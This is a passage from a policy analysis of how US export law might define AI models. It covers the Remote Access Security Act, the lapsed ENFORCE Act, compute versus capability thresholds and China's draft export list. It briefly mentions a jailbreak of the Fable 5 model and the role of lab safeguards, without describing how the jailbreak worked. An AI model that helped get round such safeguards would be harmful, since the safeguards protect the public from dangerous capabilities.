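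The Remote Access Security Act covers only items on the control list, which no longer includes model weights. It is also limited to "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents processors or storage and runs its own software on them, so using a finished chatbot does not count. The customer must be a "foreign person of concern" outside the United States, which FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) takes to mean people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary must find that the use "has demonstrated" a serious risk, not merely that it could pose one, and the power would expire after ten years.

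The Senate text mentions AI as a possible use of rented chips. One of its examples of a serious risk is training a model that makes it substantially easier to build biological weapons. The text could cover a company in Beijing that rented listed American chips to train such a model, but it would not cover one that sent prompts to Fable 5.

FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports both bills, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreign adversaries train models on American chips remotely. BIS has since partly worked around this by controlling chips bound for data centres abroad that serve such customers. The November rule does not cover chips in the United States, so the Senate bill would still make a difference there.

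Neither version has become law. The House bill reached the Senate on 13 January and went to the Banking Committee, according to Congress Docket. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still there. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can block. On 17 June, five days after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, Lawler filed the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, adding nothing about AI models (the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) listed three chip-export bills that the House had put into the defence bill, and Lawler's was not among them.

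### The ENFORCE Act of 2024

An earlier bill did define AI models for export purposes. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 because he thought BIS lacked clear legal authority over exports of AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) warned that an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

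The *ENFORCE Act*, a 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, defined an AI system as any software or hardware implementation of AI, "including artificial intelligence model weights". That wording would have removed the need to decide whether weights are technology or software. A system was "covered" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, such as helping people make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It was also covered if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so, or if it resembled models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. Commerce would have had a year to replace this interim definition with its own.

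The bill would have let the President require Americans to get a licence to export a covered system or to perform services relating to one. Hosting a model for a foreign customer is such a service, so the government could have required a licence for it without showing that a prompt exports anything. The approach came from ECRA's existing controls on support for weapons programmes. But the wording was not expressly limited to foreign customers, and a broad reading would have come close to requiring licences for AI work inside the United States.

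A further clause would have weakened one of Anthropic's possible defences. IEEPA protects informational materials, except for certain items controlled under the 1979 export act. The bill would have replaced the outdated reference to that act with one to ECRA, making it very hard for Anthropic to argue that a model controlled under the new power was protected information.

The software industry association SIIA (2024) objected that Congress should not treat AI models like encryption software, and that the US AI Safety Institute was the right body to assess them. The Foundation for American Innovation replied in *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* that the bill imposed no controls itself and only settled that BIS's authority extended to the weights of covered systems. The reply is accurate about weights but omits the power over services, which was the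 larger change.

The committee approved the bill 43–3 on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* records no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It is unclear why the bill stalled. CEPA wrote later in 2024 that the administration might not need it, because existing rules could already block the sale of models that help people make weapons. BIS evidently agreed that it could act without the bill, since it listed model weights within two weeks of the bill's lapse.

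### Training compute or tested capability

The ENFORCE Act defined models by what they can do, whereas ECCN 4E091 used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose one lab uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a general assistant that is poor at hacking, while another uses 4 × 10²⁵ to train a model that is excellent at it. The compute threshold would cover only the assistant, and a test of hacking ability would cover only the second model.

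Compute is easier to work with because a lab can calculate the total before training, so it knows in advance whether it will need a licence. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers get more capability from each operation.

A capability test measures what officials worry about, but the lab learns the result only after paying for the training. The result also depends on the testers' skill and tools. If someone finds a better way to prompt a model already on sale, its score can rise and it can become controlled even though its weights have not changed. The ENFORCE Act's reference to foreseeable modification adds to the uncertainty, because developers could probably fine-tune almost any strong general model to be better at hacking.

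Safeguards are a further difficulty. The ENFORCE Act covered systems with dangerous abilities even if their developers had added safeguards to stop people from using those abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they would have had the same status under that approach, and Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was narrow would have been irrelevant. Ignoring safeguards makes sense for weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. It makes less sense for hosted access, where the lab keeps the safeguards in place and can improve them or close an account. A good definition might therefore take safeguards into account only when a lab serves customers from its own machines, not when it sends weights abroad.

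The two methods can also work together. In September 2024 BIS proposed that developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and CEPA noted that the reports would have given the government the data to decide which models to restrict. Compute would have determined who had to report, and officials could have looked at capability afterwards. A small but dangerous model, like the second lab's, would never have triggered a report. BIS could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then collect reports on many harmless models.

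### A temporary listing with published parameters

BIS could publish criteria without new legislation by using the temporary 0Y521 entry that Mayer Brown suggests. The criteria could be based on compute, test scores or both.

The listing would work well for weights, since a lab could check its model against it before copying the file to Ireland. It would not affect the developer in Canada, because a more precise description of an item would not make a prompt an export. It also would not cover the model's answers unless BIS also listed the technical information they contain.

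A lab might train a model to fall just below the threshold. BIS could still send a letter if the model seemed dangerous, and it could revise the parameters when the temporary entry came up for renewal. Letters would then be exceptions to a known rule, unlike Lutnick's letter in June 2026, when no rule existed.

BIS could also try to cover hosted access by amending its definition of "export", and ECRA's open-ended definition leaves some room for this. But BIS would have to explain why it was abandoning the view in its cloud computing opinions, and a court might find that only Congress can make the change. Combining a temporary listing with the House bill's remote-access power would be less open to legal challenge, because the listing would identify the models and the statute would provide the power over access.

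### A separate licensing statute

All these proposals keep export law as the framework. Rozenshtein instead asks whether the United States should have a licensing regime for frontier AI at all. If the government is going to switch such models on and off, he argues, Congress should provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

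A fair process would include a right to see the government's evidence and reply to it. In an emergency, the reply could come shortly after the order. Anthropic had no such right in June.

A licensing statute also fits Commerce's apparent aim of taking the models offline for everyone, which a licence requirement for foreigners achieved only indirectly. A model that is too dangerous for public release is dangerous in an American's hands too. A statute on releasing models could apply to everyone without requiring anyone to decide whether a prompt is an export.

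Two proposals since the June order take this direct approach. The House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, was one of the four House members who questioned Lutnick about his letter. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

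Critics can fairly object that a general power to block models is more dangerous than a disputed power over exports, since a president could use it against a company he disliked. It would also restrict Americans' access to lawful tools, making a First Amendment challenge more likely. Supporters can answer that the government has already shut down two models for everyone, and that written standards and court review would make abuse harder than it was in June. That answer depends on Congress including those protections, because without them the law would allow actions like the June letter on a larger scale.

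Even with a good licensing statute, Congress would need a rule for exporting weights. A model may be safe enough to offer to the public with the lab's safeguards in place, while a copy of its weights would be unsafe in the hands of a foreign intelligence agency.

The table compares the American proposals on the three objects.

| Proposal | Weights sent abroad | Hosted access for the developer in Canada | Outputs |
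|---|---|---|---|
| House remote-access bill | No change | Licence possible after a finding of serious risk | No change |
| Senate remote-access bill | No change | Not covered | No change |
| ENFORCE Act (lapsed) | Licence possible for covered systems | Licence possible, as a service | No specific rule |
| Temporary listing | Licence needed above the published threshold | Not covered | Covered only if BIS lists the information separately |
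| Licensing statute for model releases | Needs a separate rule | Covered if the government blocks the model | Covered indirectly, through required safeguards |

### China's draft list

China's draft export controls distinguish more clearly between copies of a model and access to it. Proposed on 16 October 2026, they would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports.

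A Chinese lab in the four test cases would then have some firm answers. It might need a licence to run a restricted model on a server in Ireland, but not to answer prompts from Canada, and weights already public would be exempt. These lines are close to those BIS drew in 4E091. The June 12 letter, as Commerce and Anthropic both applied it, went much further by cutting off access.

The Chinese approach would not have helped Commerce with the Fable 5 jailbreak, and it would not stop a foreign lab from distilling a model through its API. However, providers can still close hosted accounts, and under this approach they do not have to check every user's nationality. The list is still a draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final version takes effect.

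### The case for leaving models undefined

Officials may reasonably prefer not to write a definition. Any threshold they set will quickly become outdated, and without one the Commerce Department can still act by letter in unforeseen cases.

Experience with encryption also gives reasons for caution. CEPA recalls that the Clinton administration loosened its encryption controls in 1996, after critics showed that they hurt American companies and left innocent internet users abroad less secure, with little evidence that they worked. This is an argument against broad controls rather than clear ones, since encryption companies at least knew the rules applied to their products.

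If models are left undefined, a lab facing criminal penalties will usually obey the broadest plausible reading of an order, as Anthropic did. Commerce can then in effect use a power that Congress may never have granted. BIS could remove much of that pressure with a short rule that defines only what is not an export. The rule could state that prompting a hosted model does not export the model, while preserving BIS's powers over weights, controlled technical information in answers, and services to military intelligence and weapons programmes. Labs could then serve ordinary foreign customers without guessing, and BIS would not have to set a threshold that might soon be out of date. If Commerce believes it needs more power over access, it would have to make the case to the Senate, where the House bill is pending.
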